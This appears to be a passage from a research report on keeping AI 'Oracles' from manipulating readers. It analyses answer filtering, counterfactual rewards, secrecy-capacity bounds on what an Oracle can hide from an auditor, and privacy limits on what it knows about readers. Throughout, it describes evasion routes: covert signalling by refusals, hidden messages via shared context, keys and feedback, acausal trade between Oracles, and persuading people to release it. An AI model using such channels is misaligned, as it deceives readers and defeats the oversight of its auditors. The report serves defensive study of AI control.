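An Oracle can also send a signal by refusing to answer. If the permitted answers are yes and no, silence is a third option, and the capacity rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per question. Even if a check fully determines every answer, the Oracle can choose which questions to leave unanswered. That gives it one bit per question, so eight thousand questions would be enough to send a kilobyte. The time it takes to answer is another signal, but it is easy to remove by releasing every answer after a fixed delay. Scrapping any Oracle that refuses to answer may not help, because its replacement may refuse the same questions for the same reasons.

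### Choosing the list at random

Most useful questions have many acceptable answers, and an untrustworthy Oracle will pick whichever one suits it. Simon Fischer has proposed removing most of these options without knowing which are dangerous. Before asking the question, we choose a random subset of all possible outputs, and we accept an answer only if it is in that subset. If dangerous answers are much rarer than acceptable ones, the subset will probably contain some acceptable answers and no dangerous ones.

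The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). If a fraction d of the outputs is harmful, each randomly chosen output has probability d of being harmful, so the probability that n of them include a harmful one is at most nd.

Writing down the random part would be impractical, so Fischer uses a hash function, a rule that assigns every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1. We pick the rule at random and accept only outputs numbered 0, which keeps about one output in m. Suppose there are 10¹² acceptable answers, a million of which are dangerous, and m is 10⁹. By Fischer's formulas, the chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most 10⁶/10⁹, or one in a thousand, and the chance that no acceptable answer survives is also less than one in a thousand. About a thousand answers typically remain, which leaves the Oracle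 about ten bits of choice.

Fischer's bound and Armstrong's are the same inequality. A random guess finds a key with probability 2^−|K|, and substituting this for d and N for n turns nd into N/2^|K|. Armstrong's puzzle fixes the list and randomises the key, whereas Fischer fixes the harmful outputs and randomises the list. Outside the puzzle, |K| therefore corresponds to log₂(1/d), a measure of how rare harmful answers are.

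The same reasoning gives a limit on steering. Suppose we draw n default answers, the kind a trusted source would give, and let the Oracle pick one of them. It can make any outcome at most n times as likely as a single default answer would. For example, if an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of following a single default answer, letting the Oracle choose from eight raises that chance to at most eight in a million. This limit doesn't depend on secrecy or on an auditor.

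Limiting the length of the answer does not, however, protect against outcomes that are already likely. Critics of Fischer's proposal argue that dangerous answers are common, because plans that leave a computer system insecure far outnumber plans that secure it. In one of their examples, an Oracle drawing up a plan for medical research chooses the one of two ordinary databases that has a weak default password. Somebody then steals the Oracle's own code, and nobody sees anything suspicious in the plan. Another participant correctly replied that the Oracle wouldn't choose the database, only between whole plans drawn at random. But if half of all plans use the weak database, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two random plans does, so a single bit of choice raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

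Fischer's bound also assumes that the harmful outputs are the same whichever list we draw. This is reasonable for a sentence that would frighten people on any list, but not for a coded signal to an accomplice who has seen the list, since the two could agree that the first item always means "now". And if the Oracle refuses to answer, we may be tempted to lower m and try again, so it could keep refusing until the random part is large enough to include something dangerous.

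### Nobody knows the length of the key

Armstrong's remedy depends on keeping N far below 2^|K|, but Alice doesn't know |K|. She could try to measure it by testing. If a trusted source gives a million answers and none does any harm, she can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than three in a million are harmful, which corresponds to a key of at least 18 bits. With ten allowed answers, the risk per question would then be at most three in 100,000. To show in the same way that the key is at least 40 bits long, she would need more than three trillion harmless answers. These figures are this report's own calculations. Testing can therefore justify only very short lists, and only if the testers recognise harm when it happens.

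Computer security has a similar problem with covert channels, which are ways of leaking information that a system's designers didn't intend. Engineers traditionally rated such a channel by its capacity. In *Covert Channels*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge how vulnerable a system is, and they add a "small message criterion". *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out, such as one protected by a password, from systems that fail only if information leaks at a high enough rate. Even a channel that carries one bit a day can leak a 128-bit encryption key in just over four months.

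A person making a decision seems closer to the password, because once someone has signed a contract or released an Oracle, it makes little difference how slowly the information arrived. The length of the key also varies by reader and by question, and experiments on very short persuasive messages can only give examples of it. Earlier answers may shorten the key. If a reader has come to trust the Oracle over several months, "yes" may persuade them of something that would once have taken a page of argument.

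For some questions, the key is plainly no longer than the answer. A single bit, for example, can mislead a reader who asks whether to have an operation. Shortening the answer protects the reader from things they didn't ask about, such as a moving plea for the Oracle's release, but not from a wrong answer to the question they did ask. A participant in Armstrong's contest gave a more worrying example. Suppose the Oracle recommends one action from a list, and one of those actions would stop an unfriendly AI that is about to emerge. If that AI would reward the Oracle generously, the Oracle will recommend something else. This can happen even when the list is very short and every item on it looks harmless.

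### The counterfactual Oracle

Armstrong's other design puts no limit on what the Oracle can say. Instead, it aims to remove the Oracle's reason for manipulating anyone, by rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. The Oracle writes an answer, which goes into sealed storage.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. It does so with a small probability, ε.
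3. If it erases the answer, people never see it. An automatic system compares a sealed copy with what actually happens and gives the Oracle a reward.
4. If it doesn't, people read the answer and use it, and the Oracle gets nothing.

The reward, as *Problems with counterfactual oracles* writes it, is

R′ = R × I_E,

where E is the event that nobody sees the answer, I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and R is the reward for accuracy. The expected reward is ε times the average of R when nobody has seen the answer. What readers would do with the answer doesn't appear anywhere in this quantity, so the Oracle gains nothing by influencing them.

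Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on forecasts for 26 simulated companies. A counterfactual Oracle has to learn what each company would earn if nobody saw a forecast, so its best answer for the company in the earlier example is 6, not the self-fulfilling 10.5. A forecast of 6 is accurate if nobody reads it but too low if investors do, because the company then earns 7.8.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, considers it a basic flaw to assume that people will never learn the Oracle's answer. They consult the Oracle in order to act on the answer, so the assumption is false as soon as they ask. Heitzig would let the Oracle keep its influence but remove its choice between answers. It has a choice because a question often has several self-fulfilling answers. Suppose investors would make a start-up succeed with probability 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, depending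 on which figure the Oracle announces. All three figures would pass an accuracy check, so the Oracle would still have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of choice over the start-up's chance of success.

Heitzig's Oracle reports a range instead of a number, and a fixed mathematical rule determines the range. Under certain assumptions, one end is the value that would occur without an answer. The other is the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by starting from the first value and repeatedly updating the forecast. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5. The Oracle has no choice about what to report, provided that its estimates of how people would react to each possible report are honest. Heitzig leaves open how to train those estimates, since we only observe the reaction to the report the Oracle actually gives.

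The counterfactual Oracle also learns slowly. If ε is 1%, a hundred questions produce one graded answer on average. Raising ε speeds up learning but loses more answers. People also have to resist asking again after an erasure, because the second answer could influence the events used to grade the first. A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested telling the Oracle to assume that all its future answers will go unread too. Armstrong replied that the Oracle would then base its answers on an event of probability εⁿ, in which someone has asked n times and received no answer. With ε at 1% and n at 3, that probability is one in a million.

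*Problems with counterfactual oracles* points out that the design also does not stop people from reading a harmful answer that the Oracle produces by accident. An Oracle that is still learning may try answers almost at random. One participant in the discussion thought it had an infinitesimal chance of stumbling on a message that would persuade people to release it. That chance is 2^−|K| for each random answer, so it is small only if the key K is long.

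A harmful answer can be an accurate prediction. Wei Dai suggested asking a counterfactual Oracle to predict the best posts that AI safety researchers would write on their forum if they never saw the Oracle's answer. But if a hostile AI would emerge in the meantime, it could write some of those posts, and the Oracle would pass them on to the present. If people asked one Oracle to predict the output of the next in a long chain, a hostile AI decades in the future could also send messages to the present. As a partial fix, participants in the contest proposed that people stop using Oracles for N days whenever an Oracle that predicts N days ahead has its answer erased. A short list of answers would also help, because it limits how much such an AI could send.

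According to *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, two counterfactual Oracles can also trade with each other. Each hides in its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. The design could be in the last few digits of a forecast, where it would barely reduce the forecast's accuracy. Each Oracle helps the other in worlds where people read its answer, and benefits in worlds where they read only the other's.

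In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai disputes Armstrong and O'Rorke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful". One remaining problem is that training may not produce an Oracle that pursues the reward its designers wrote down. An Oracle that cares about anything beyond the current question again has a motive to steer its readers, and answers of unlimited length give it the means to do so.

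Researchers are still developing both the design and its alternatives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking an AI to predict events as if its output had no influence, and having a second copy assess whether revealing the prediction would be harmful. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes predictors compete in a zero-sum game so that none gains from a self-fulfilling prediction, but has demonstrated this only in a toy environment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, whether or not anyone reads them. The paper proves that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and nothing in the training favours them.

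This is Fischer's argument applied to whole AI systems instead of answers, so it depends on how rare dangerous systems are. Bengio and colleagues expect them to be very rare, because causing a serious harm would take many coordinated errors across many questions. That is plausible for an elaborate plot but less plausible for a harm that takes only one wrong answer, and their proof doesn't cover harms that can happen by chance.

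## The case for secrecy capacity as a bound on hidden influence

A limit based on secrecy capacity would restrict only what an Oracle could tell one listener without another finding out. It differs from a short list of answers, which limits what the Oracle can say, and from a counterfactual reward, which limits its reasons for saying it. The Oracle could still write at any length, so the limit would suit questions that need long answers, such as how to treat an illness.

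To use the theory, we have to decide who the two listeners are. There are at least two sensible ways to do this, both proposed in this report. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists how much an AI can hide in its outputs as an open problem.

| | Editor model | Auditor model |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A trusted editor who rewrites the Oracle's answer | The Oracle |
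| Intended receiver | The reader's considered judgement | The reader |
| Eavesdropper | The reader's impulsive side | The auditor |
| A high secrecy capacity is | Good: the editor can inform judgement without stirring impulse | Bad: the Oracle can tell the reader a lot behind the auditor's back |

### The editor model

People regret decisions they made in a hurry more often than decisions they thought over. If manipulation works mainly by triggering impulsive reactions, a trusted editor could rewrite the Oracle's answer to keep the content readers need for considered judgement and remove whatever triggers those reactions. For the laptop buyer, "only three left" might become one line in a table of stock levels.

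Let W be the content, X the edited text, Y what judgement receives from the text and Z what impulse receives from it. The general secrecy formula, max [I(V;Y) − I(V;Z)], gives the highest rate, in bits per channel use (per sentence, for example), at which the editor can convey content to judgement while conveying almost none of it to impulse. Unlike a hostile Oracle, the editor wants secrecy, so both the achievability theorem and the converse are useful here.

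This restricts steering because impulsive acts can depend on the answer only through Z. If replacing one answer with another changes the distribution of Z by at most δ in total variation, it changes the probability of any impulsive act by at most δ. The bound on Z has to hold for every pair of answers, not just typical ones, because the Oracle chooses the answer. Any remaining influence has to pass through judgement, and the model does not limit that kind of influence. A false but plausible argument would reach the reader intact, and the editor might believe it too.

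The simplest assumption is that impulse receives a degraded version of what judgement receives, with the same content but more errors. If judgement misreads a yes/no statement 5% of the time and impulse 20%, the secrecy capacity is 0.436 bits per use, as in the earlier example. If judgement instead receives a degraded version of what impulse receives, the secrecy capacity is zero, because the editor can't send judgement any information without sending impulse at least as much.

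Impulse may also respond to cues that judgement misses. Whether this is fatal depends on what else impulse responds to. Suppose the editor can separately set whether a text's argument is sound and whether its wording is exciting, and each feature carries one bit.

| Judgement picks up | Impulse picks up | Secrecy capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and wording | Wording | 1 bit |
| Argument | Wording | 1 bit |
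| Argument | Argument and wording | 0 |
| Argument and wording | Argument and wording | 0 |

In the second row, neither listener receives a degraded version of what the other receives. The editor can choose the wording without regard to the argument, and impulse then receives no information about whether the argument is sound. Subtracting one channel's capacity from the other's would wrongly suggest that the editor can do nothing, because both capacities are one bit. The order is reversed only in the third row, where impulse receives everything that judgement does and more.

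### Can fast and considered reading be ordered?

Psychologists have argued for decades about how fast and slow thinking differ. In the traditional picture, fast thinking is effortless, while slow thinking takes effort and reaches some answers that fast thinking cannot. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives the example of two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. One tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the other holds a hundred, nine of them red. The small tray offers the better chance, 10% against 9%, but people often prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. If slow thinking takes in the ratio and fast thinking only the count, an editor could make use of that difference.

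This picture relies on what De Neys calls exclusivity, the assumption that fast thinking cannot reach some answers. Early studies supported it. People who gave the considered answer tended to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure often made such answers rarer. But later studies, including large replications, often found weak effects or none, and De Neys concludes that exclusivity has no solid support in research on logic, morality or cooperation. In a 2019 meta-analysis, limiting deliberation increased cooperative choices by only 3.1% on average. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that time pressure and mental load make analytical answers only slightly less common. When people answer quickly and then get a chance to reconsider, most of those who end up with the analytical answer gave it the first time.

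If that is right, readers understand statements almost as well on impulse as they do using judgement. For example, if readers understood a yes/no statement correctly 90% of the time after reflection and 85% of the time at a glance (invented figures), the secrecy capacity would be h(0.15) − h(0.10) = 0.141 bits per statement. The editor would then need about seven statements to deliver one bit to judgement alone.

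Other research suggests that what looks like fast logic is a cruder response to repeated words. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) discusses experiments in which people rate how believable a conclusion is and ignore whether it follows from the premises. People find "the cancer is cured" more believable after "if the tumor disappears then the cancer is cured" than after "if the tumor disappears then the cancer progresses". Some researchers took this as a sign of intuitive logic. An earlier experiment led by Ghasemi tested this with arguments whose conclusions repeat the wording of the premises but do not follow from them. People rated these conclusions as more believable too, so they seem to have been responding to the repeated words. This resembles the second row of the table, where impulse depends on the wording and judgement depends on the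 argument, and it helps an editor who knows which surface cues matter.

Exclusivity also has defenders. In *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023) reply to De Neys that research on how people work out what others are thinking offers abundant evidence for it. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* argues that critics have treated many different theories as one, and defends a version in which fast processes supply a default response unless reasoning intervenes. At the other extreme, some researchers think that intuition and deliberation follow the same rules. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* cites a brain-imaging study in which the same brain networks were active whether people judged emotional faces intuitively or deliberately. If the reader has only one listener, Y and Z are identical and the secrecy capacity is zero.

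The order therefore seems to vary from task to task, so nobody can assume it for advice in general. To test it for even one task, an experimenter would have to show many versions of a text to hurried and unhurried readers, record which version led to which response, and check whether adding noise to the unhurried responses reproduces the hurried ones. Comparing how often people give each answer would not be enough.

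A worse problem for the editor model is that its two listeners, judgement and impulse, belong to the same reader. A reader who works out from a table that three laptops remain may feel hurried a moment later. If what judgement understands reaches impulse, Z eventually contains the message, and the secrecy capacity is zero however the two read at first. In the model's favour, the theory assumes an eavesdropper who extracts everything a signal contains, and impulse surely doesn't. But basing a guarantee on impulse's limits would require a precise account of them, which psychology doesn't have. The editor model is therefore more useful as a reason to write plainly than as a bound.

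### The auditor model

The auditor model doesn't divide the reader in two. The Oracle sends an answer X, the reader receives Y, and the auditor receives Z. Let W be anything the Oracle might want to act on without the auditor knowing, such as an aim it is pursuing. The bound comes from the same reasoning as Wyner's converse:

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;Y,Z) = I(W;Z) + I(W;Y|Z) ≤ I(W;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The first step holds because someone who sees both copies knows at least as much about W as someone who sees only the reader's copy. The equality splits that knowledge into what the auditor's copy reveals and what the reader's copy adds. The last step follows from the data-processing inequality, because W affects both listeners only through the answer. The reader's action can reveal no more about W than Y does.

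The reader's behaviour can therefore reveal at most I(X;Y|Z) more bits about the Oracle's aim than the auditor's copy does. This holds for a single answer and for any code, even if the reader never knowingly decodes a message. Over n answers on a memoryless channel, this difference is at most n × max I(X;Y|Z). If the auditor's copy is a degraded version of the reader's, this bound equals n times the secrecy capacity, or nC_S. If neither copy is a degraded version of the other, the bound still holds but may be larger than nC_S.

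The bound on hidden influence depends on how the auditor's copy differs from the reader's. Suppose the Oracle speaks its answers aloud and the auditor reads a transcript. If listeners can distinguish four tones of voice and the transcript leaves them out, the Oracle can send listeners up to two bits per sentence that the auditor doesn't see, or 100 bits in an answer of fifty sentences. If the auditor instead reads the full text of a random tenth of a hundred yes/no answers, the Oracle can hide up to 90 bits. Reading nine answers in ten reduces that bound to 10 bits, still enough to pick out one message from about a thousand.

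With a complete log, the bound falls to zero. The reader's copy is then a degraded version of the auditor's, so I(X;Y|Z) is zero, and the auditor can learn at least as much about the Oracle's aim from the log as from the reader's action. This is the best argument for applying secrecy capacity to advice. It holds for answers of any length, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate an error rate, understand how the Oracle works, or know how persuasive it is. Many AI services deliver their answers as text, which makes an exact copy easy to keep.

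A log also helps an auditor who can't work out what an answer is meant to do. Without decoding a hidden message, the auditor can show the same answer to other people and see what they do. If it pushes most of them toward the same insurance policy, that is evidence that the answer was meant to steer readers.

### An auditor who hears every word

In practice, people who overhear a conversation understand less of it than the people taking part. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark. One person described a series of pictures so that a partner could put matching cards in the same order. The partner, who could ask questions, did so almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word but couldn't speak got about 80% of the cards right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Others, who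 listened to recordings that began at the third round, got only 68–73% right, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

This is consistent with the theorem, but it shows how much the theorem assumes. The formula assumes that the auditor knows what the speakers mean by their words and can infer everything an ideal listener could from the signal. Partners in such experiments develop their own vocabulary. Wang and colleagues analysed conversations in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets over repeated rounds. The students used about half as many words in the second round as in the first, and by the third and fourth they had usually settled on short labels. Someone who missed the first round may not know which basket a label refers to.

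Wang and colleagues also gave the transcripts and pictures to seven AI models. The students had matched every card correctly, whereas the best average score for any model in any round was 76.5%. The models did not consistently improve as they read more rounds by the same pair. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do as auditors. The human results are harder to dismiss, because those overhearers were native listeners and had no other task.

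None of these students was trying to hide anything, but people can also conceal their meaning deliberately. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) cite experiments in which partners tried to keep overhearers from knowing what they were referring to.

An auditor can reduce both disadvantages by listening from the first message and by taking part in the conversation. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) cites a study of group conversations in which overhearers understood less than "side participants", people whom the speakers accept as part of the conversation. The side participants understood nearly as well as the people being addressed. An auditor who may interrupt and ask the Oracle what it meant is closer to a side participant than one who reads the log a week later.

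### Private context as a shared key

Some of what overhearers lack is knowledge that the two speakers share, and this knowledge works as a secret key. Such a key protects a message, whereas Armstrong's key was itself a message for the Oracle to send. The key's rate, R_K, is the number of bits of fresh shared secret available per use of the channel.

Schaefer, Khisti and Poor (2017), in *Secure Broadcasting Using Independent Secret Keys*, review what a key is worth. If the eavesdropper's signal is a degraded version of the receiver's, the secrecy capacity becomes

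C = max min{I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) + R_K, I(X;Y)}, taken over all p(x).

Each bit of key therefore adds one hidden bit, until the hidden rate reaches the reader's full capacity. With error rates of 5% for the reader and 20% for the auditor, a key of 0.1 bits per use raises the hidden rate from 0.436 to 0.536 bits per use. A key of 0.278 bits per use raises it to 0.714, the reader's full capacity.

The change matters more for an auditor who relies on a complete log. If the receiver's signal is a degraded version of the eavesdropper's, the formula in Schaefer and colleagues reduces to min{R_K, I(X;Y)}, again maximised over p(x). If everyone sees the same text, it is min{R_K, H(X)}. The upper limit therefore rises from zero to R_K, and giving the auditor a better view of the text doesn't lower it.

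For an Oracle, the key is anything that it and the reader know and the auditor doesn't. It might come from earlier conversations, the reader's email, or a family joke. A fact with a thousand equally plausible values provides about ten bits of key. The reader can use the key without doing any cryptography, just by reacting to an allusion that means nothing to anyone else. The earlier test of showing the answer to other people would miss this, because they wouldn't react.

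Let K be a fixed stock of facts that the Oracle and the reader privately share, with entropy H(K). If K is unrelated to the Oracle's aim, the same steps as before show that the reader's action reveals at most H(K) bits more about the aim than a complete log does, however long the conversation lasts. This limit depends on measuring what the eavesdropper learns from the whole conversation. *Previous Messages Provide the Key to Achieve Shannon Capacity* (Shah, Parameswaran and Sharma, 2014) shows that if the eavesdropper's knowledge of each message is measured separately, the hidden rate can climb to the full capacity of the receiver's channel, as long as it starts above zero. In the example above, it would climb from 0.436 to 0.714 without any outside key. The earlier limit still applies to all the messages taken together, because the eavesdropper learns how they are related, but an auditor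 who checks answers one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them.

The obvious remedy is to give the auditor everything the Oracle knows about the reader. The key then isn't secret, so R_K is zero. But the reader loses some privacy, and may prefer to keep personal facts from the Oracle instead.

### Help from a third party

The reader may also get help from someone else. For example, a patient might listen to spoken advice with a carer beside them who corrects anything the patient mishears. An auditor listening from another room hears both the advice and the corrections.

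Loyka and Merhav (2023), in *The Secrecy Capacity of the Wiretap Channel With Additive Noise*, study an idealised version of this. The channel adds noise to a continuous signal such as sound or radio. A helper observes the receiver's noise and describes it at a limited rate, R_h. They prove that for a degraded channel this help raises the secrecy capacity by exactly R_h. The gain is the same if the eavesdropper also hears the help, and no larger if the helper knows the secret message.

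For an auditor, the more worrying case is a channel on which the receiver gets a noisier version of the eavesdropper's signal. Without help, the secrecy capacity is then zero. Loyka and Merhav prove that with help it is R_h, even if the eavesdropper gets the same help. This is because the help describes the receiver's noise, which differs from the eavesdropper's, just as the carer corrects the patient's mistakes and not the different ones made by the auditor in the next room. The capacity can't exceed R_h in this case because receiving a description T in addition to Y adds at most H(T) bits of information.

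Public help is useless in two cases. Either the eavesdropper's noise is identical to the receiver's, so each correction helps both equally, or the eavesdropper hears no noise. An auditor with the exact words of the advice has no mistakes to correct, and could work out what any patient with a helpful carer would understand. A slightly faulty record is much worse than a perfect one, because the hidden rate stays at R_h as the noise in the auditor's copy shrinks, and drops to zero only when the noise disappears. These theorems cover continuous signals, and text would need its own, but they are a reason to keep the original file rather than a summary.

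Private replies from the reader can help the Oracle in a similar way. Loyka and Merhav cite an earlier result for Gaussian channels: if the receiver can send secret feedback at rate R_f, the secrecy capacity rises to

min{C₀, C_S0 + R_f},

where C₀ is the channel's ordinary capacity and C_S0 is its secrecy capacity without feedback. An auditor who logs the Oracle's answers but not the reader's questions has left such a line open.

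### Readers who learn and remember

The formulas so far assume that the channel behaves the same way on every use. But Hänggi, Méndez Veiga and Wang (2024) point out in *Security for Adversarial Wiretap Channels* that errors in real channels come in bursts or depend on the weather, and that in the worst case an adversary sets the conditions.

Information theorists describe such a channel by giving it a state, s, which changes the probabilities of each output. An arbitrarily varying wiretap channel is one in which an adversary picks the sequence of states. In the version that Boche, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographic and Information-theoretic Security Capacities for General Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels*, analyse, a jammer who knows the code chooses the states. The eavesdropper knows which states the jammer chose, but the sender and the receiver don't. In some such channels,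 the jammer can imitate a genuine message so well that the receiver can't tell which one was sent, and the capacity is zero unless the sender and receiver share randomness. Otherwise, the secrecy capacity is

C = lim (1/n) max [min I(U;Yⁿ) − max I(U;Zⁿ|sⁿ)],

where U plays the part of V in the earlier formula. The outer maximum is over the sender's strategies. The inner minimum is over the long-run mixtures of states that the jammer could use, and the inner maximum is over all state sequences sⁿ. The sender has to plan for the mixture that is worst for the receiver and the sequence that is best for the eavesdropper.

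Unlike Wyner's formula, which involves a single use of the channel and which anyone can evaluate, this one involves blocks of n uses as n goes to infinity, and no finite calculation is sure to give the answer. Boche and colleagues say that a full characterisation is still open. The problem also arises without hostile jammers. *Finite State Markov Wiretap Channel with Delayed Feedback* (2016) noted that nobody had found a single-use formula for some wiretap channels whose states merely have memory.

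A reader who learns and remembers is a channel with a state. The state is what the reader knows, believes and trusts before reading the next answer. It affects what the reader takes from that answer, and the answer then changes it. Here the sender influences the state, instead of a jammer working against the sender. Someone setting an upper limit on an Oracle's hidden influence would therefore have to reverse the formula's worst-case assumption and assume the states that are best for the reader's reception and worst for the auditor's.

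The closest match in the literature is a channel with action-dependent states, where the sender's actions help determine the state. *Covert Communication via Action-Dependent States* (2025) studies senders who want to hide that they are communicating, a stricter requirement than hiding what they say. On an ordinary noisy channel, the number of bits they can hide typically grows only as the square root of the number of uses, so a hundred times as many uses hide only ten times as many bits. The paper finds that a sender who can shape the states can exceed this limit by hiding more information in them.

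A ceiling on the hidden rate can stop holding when the reader changes. Suppose the auditor misunderstands 8% of the Oracle's yes/no remarks. A new reader misunderstands 15% of them, so the hidden rate is zero, and an evaluator would judge the arrangement safe at this stage. After a month of use, the reader has learned the Oracle's habits of speech and misunderstands only 3%. The hidden rate is now h(0.08) − h(0.03) = 0.208 bits per remark, or about 21 bits in a hundred remarks, even though nobody has altered the Oracle or the auditor.

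Limiting how the states can vary makes the theory easier. Hänggi and colleagues consider adversaries who can put the states in any order but can't change how often each occurs. They show that the usual secrecy capacity can still be reached if the channel is sufficiently symmetric. But nobody has reason to think readers' states obey such a rule.

A complete log avoids most of this trouble. Suppose the auditor has a log of both sides of the conversation from the first message, and the Oracle started with no private knowledge of this reader. The Oracle's aim and the reader's private thoughts are then independent at the start. They stay independent given the log, because each new message depends only on the log and one side's private information. The reader's eventual action therefore reveals no more about the aim than the log does, however much the reader has changed. These two conditions are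 enough for a ceiling of zero, whereas a higher ceiling requires a model of the reader at every stage.

The theorem assumes an auditor with unlimited computing power. A real auditor's power is limited, so two parties who share no secret can agree on one in public using ordinary cryptography that the auditor couldn't break. Few people reading medical advice would do this, but an AI assistant reading it on their behalf could.

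### Influence in plain view

A more basic limitation of the auditor model is that secrecy capacity restricts only one of the two terms in the bound on what the reader's action reveals. The other term, I(W;Z), is what the auditor's copy reveals about the Oracle's aim, and it can be as large as the answer allows. An Oracle that doesn't try to hide its aim can therefore steer its readers as far as its answers can influence them, even with a hidden rate of zero.

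Influence that the auditor can see can still harm the reader, who would have to learn how it came about in order to reject it. If the auditor notices that the Oracle mentions low stock only to people who are about to buy, this helps the laptop buyer only if the auditor tells them in time or can withhold the answer. A persuasive answer may also persuade the auditor.

The log may not look suspicious. It contains a true statement about how many laptops remain, which the auditor can read in full and confirm with the shop. The buyer reads the same statement and buys the more expensive laptop.

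## The case for limiting what the AI knows about its reader

An AI can tailor its answers only to what it knows, so one way to protect readers is to limit what the Oracle knows about them. For example, a warning that only three laptops remain works best on someone who is about to buy and hates to miss out. An Oracle that can't identify such readers has to give the warning to everybody or to nobody. Limiting what the Oracle knows would also help an auditor, since the Oracle and the reader would have fewer private facts to use as a shared key.

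Here the reader is the sender and wants to ask a question without revealing personal facts. As in Wyner's original problem, the sender wants secrecy and can choose the code.

The most ambitious version of this view is that an AI should not model people at all. *Thoughts on Human Models* imagines that an AI has designed a transit system for a new city, and we have to decide whether to build it. If the AI knows nothing about people, it could not have tailored the design to look good to us, so our approval is decent evidence that the design is good. But an AI with a model of what people approve of may have found a design that merely looks good, which is easier to produce. The post compares this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. It also argues that a small change, such as a bug, could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that manipulates them.

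A more modest version lets the AI know about people in general but not about the particular reader. This is more practical, because a model trained on human writing will have learned a good deal about people whether or not anyone wanted it to. It also protects less, because an Oracle that knows nothing about this reader may still know that warnings about low stock make people hurry.

### A receiver who is also the eavesdropper

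The wiretap theorems require two receivers, but here the same machine should receive the question and not learn about the reader. It receives only one signal, so the secrecy capacity is zero. The idea still works because the reader wants to hide something correlated with the question, not the question itself.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, study this problem, and point out that it differs from the wiretap channel for exactly this reason. Let S be the private trait, X the question the reader has in mind, and Y what the reader actually sends. The reader chooses a rule, p(y|x), for turning questions into messages. The privacy funnel is the problem of choosing the rule that leaks least about the trait while still revealing at least R bits about the question:

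minimise I(S;Y) subject to I(X;Y) ≥ R.

Suppose readers ask a financial Oracle about either loans or savings, and the trait is whether they are short of money. Both questions are equally common, and so are both kinds of reader. Of the readers who are short of money, 80% ask about loans, and of the others, 80% ask about savings. Asking plainly then leaks 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits about the trait. An Oracle that wants to know who is desperate enough to accept a bad loan would be right 80% of the time instead of 50%. (The application to an Oracle and the figures here are this report's own.)

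The reader can blur the question, but this also makes it less useful:

| What the reader does | Bits revealed about the question | Bits leaked about the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Asks plainly | 1 | 0.278 |
| Sends the wrong question 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.173 |
| Sends nothing 47% of the time, and otherwise asks plainly | 0.531 | 0.148 |
| Sends nothing | 0 | 0 |

Staying silent is better than sending the wrong question, and no other rule does better in this example. For every bit the Oracle learns about the question, it also learns at least 0.278 bits about the reader's trait.

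With more than two possible questions, the reader can sometimes do better. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) uses the term "perfect privacy" for a message that reveals something about the data and nothing about the trait. Suppose a third question, about exchange rates, is as common as each of the other two, and half the people who ask it are short of money. A reader could tell the Oracle only whether their question is about exchange rates. Half the people who ask the other two questions are also short of money, so the message doesn't reveal whether the reader is, but it conveys 0.918 of the 1.585 bits needed to identify the question.

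For larger problems, Makhdoumi and colleagues offer a simple algorithm that starts by letting the reader ask anything plainly. It then repeatedly merges the two messages whose merger would reduce the leakage most, as long as the messages still reveal R bits. In practice, this replaces specific questions with vaguer ones. Each merger is the best available at that step, but the resulting rule may not be the best overall, because the funnel is not a convex problem.

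A reader can also ask an Oracle about loans and savings together and read only the answer they need. The Oracle then learns nothing about which question they had in mind, and so nothing about the trait. This doesn't prevent tailoring, because the Oracle knows that four fifths of the people who read its answer about loans will be short of money, and it can write that answer for them. By choosing which answer to read, the reader picks the version aimed at people like them, and it suits their trait as often as if they had asked only that question. A single answer to both questions would avoid this, but it would have to be vague.

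Leakage also accumulates. If a reader asks five questions, each of which matches the trait 80% of the time independently of the others, an Oracle that guesses the trait from the majority will be right 94% of the time. The reader also has to decide in advance which traits to protect, because a rule that hides whether someone is short of money may reveal their age.

### What a bit about the reader buys

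A theorem from control theory seems to put a price on each bit the Oracle learns. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a controller that observes the state of a system, X, and takes an action, C, which moves the system to a new state, X′. The controller is trying to make the new state predictable, which means reducing its entropy. They prove that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C),

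where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy that any action can achieve without observing the state. Each bit the controller observes therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

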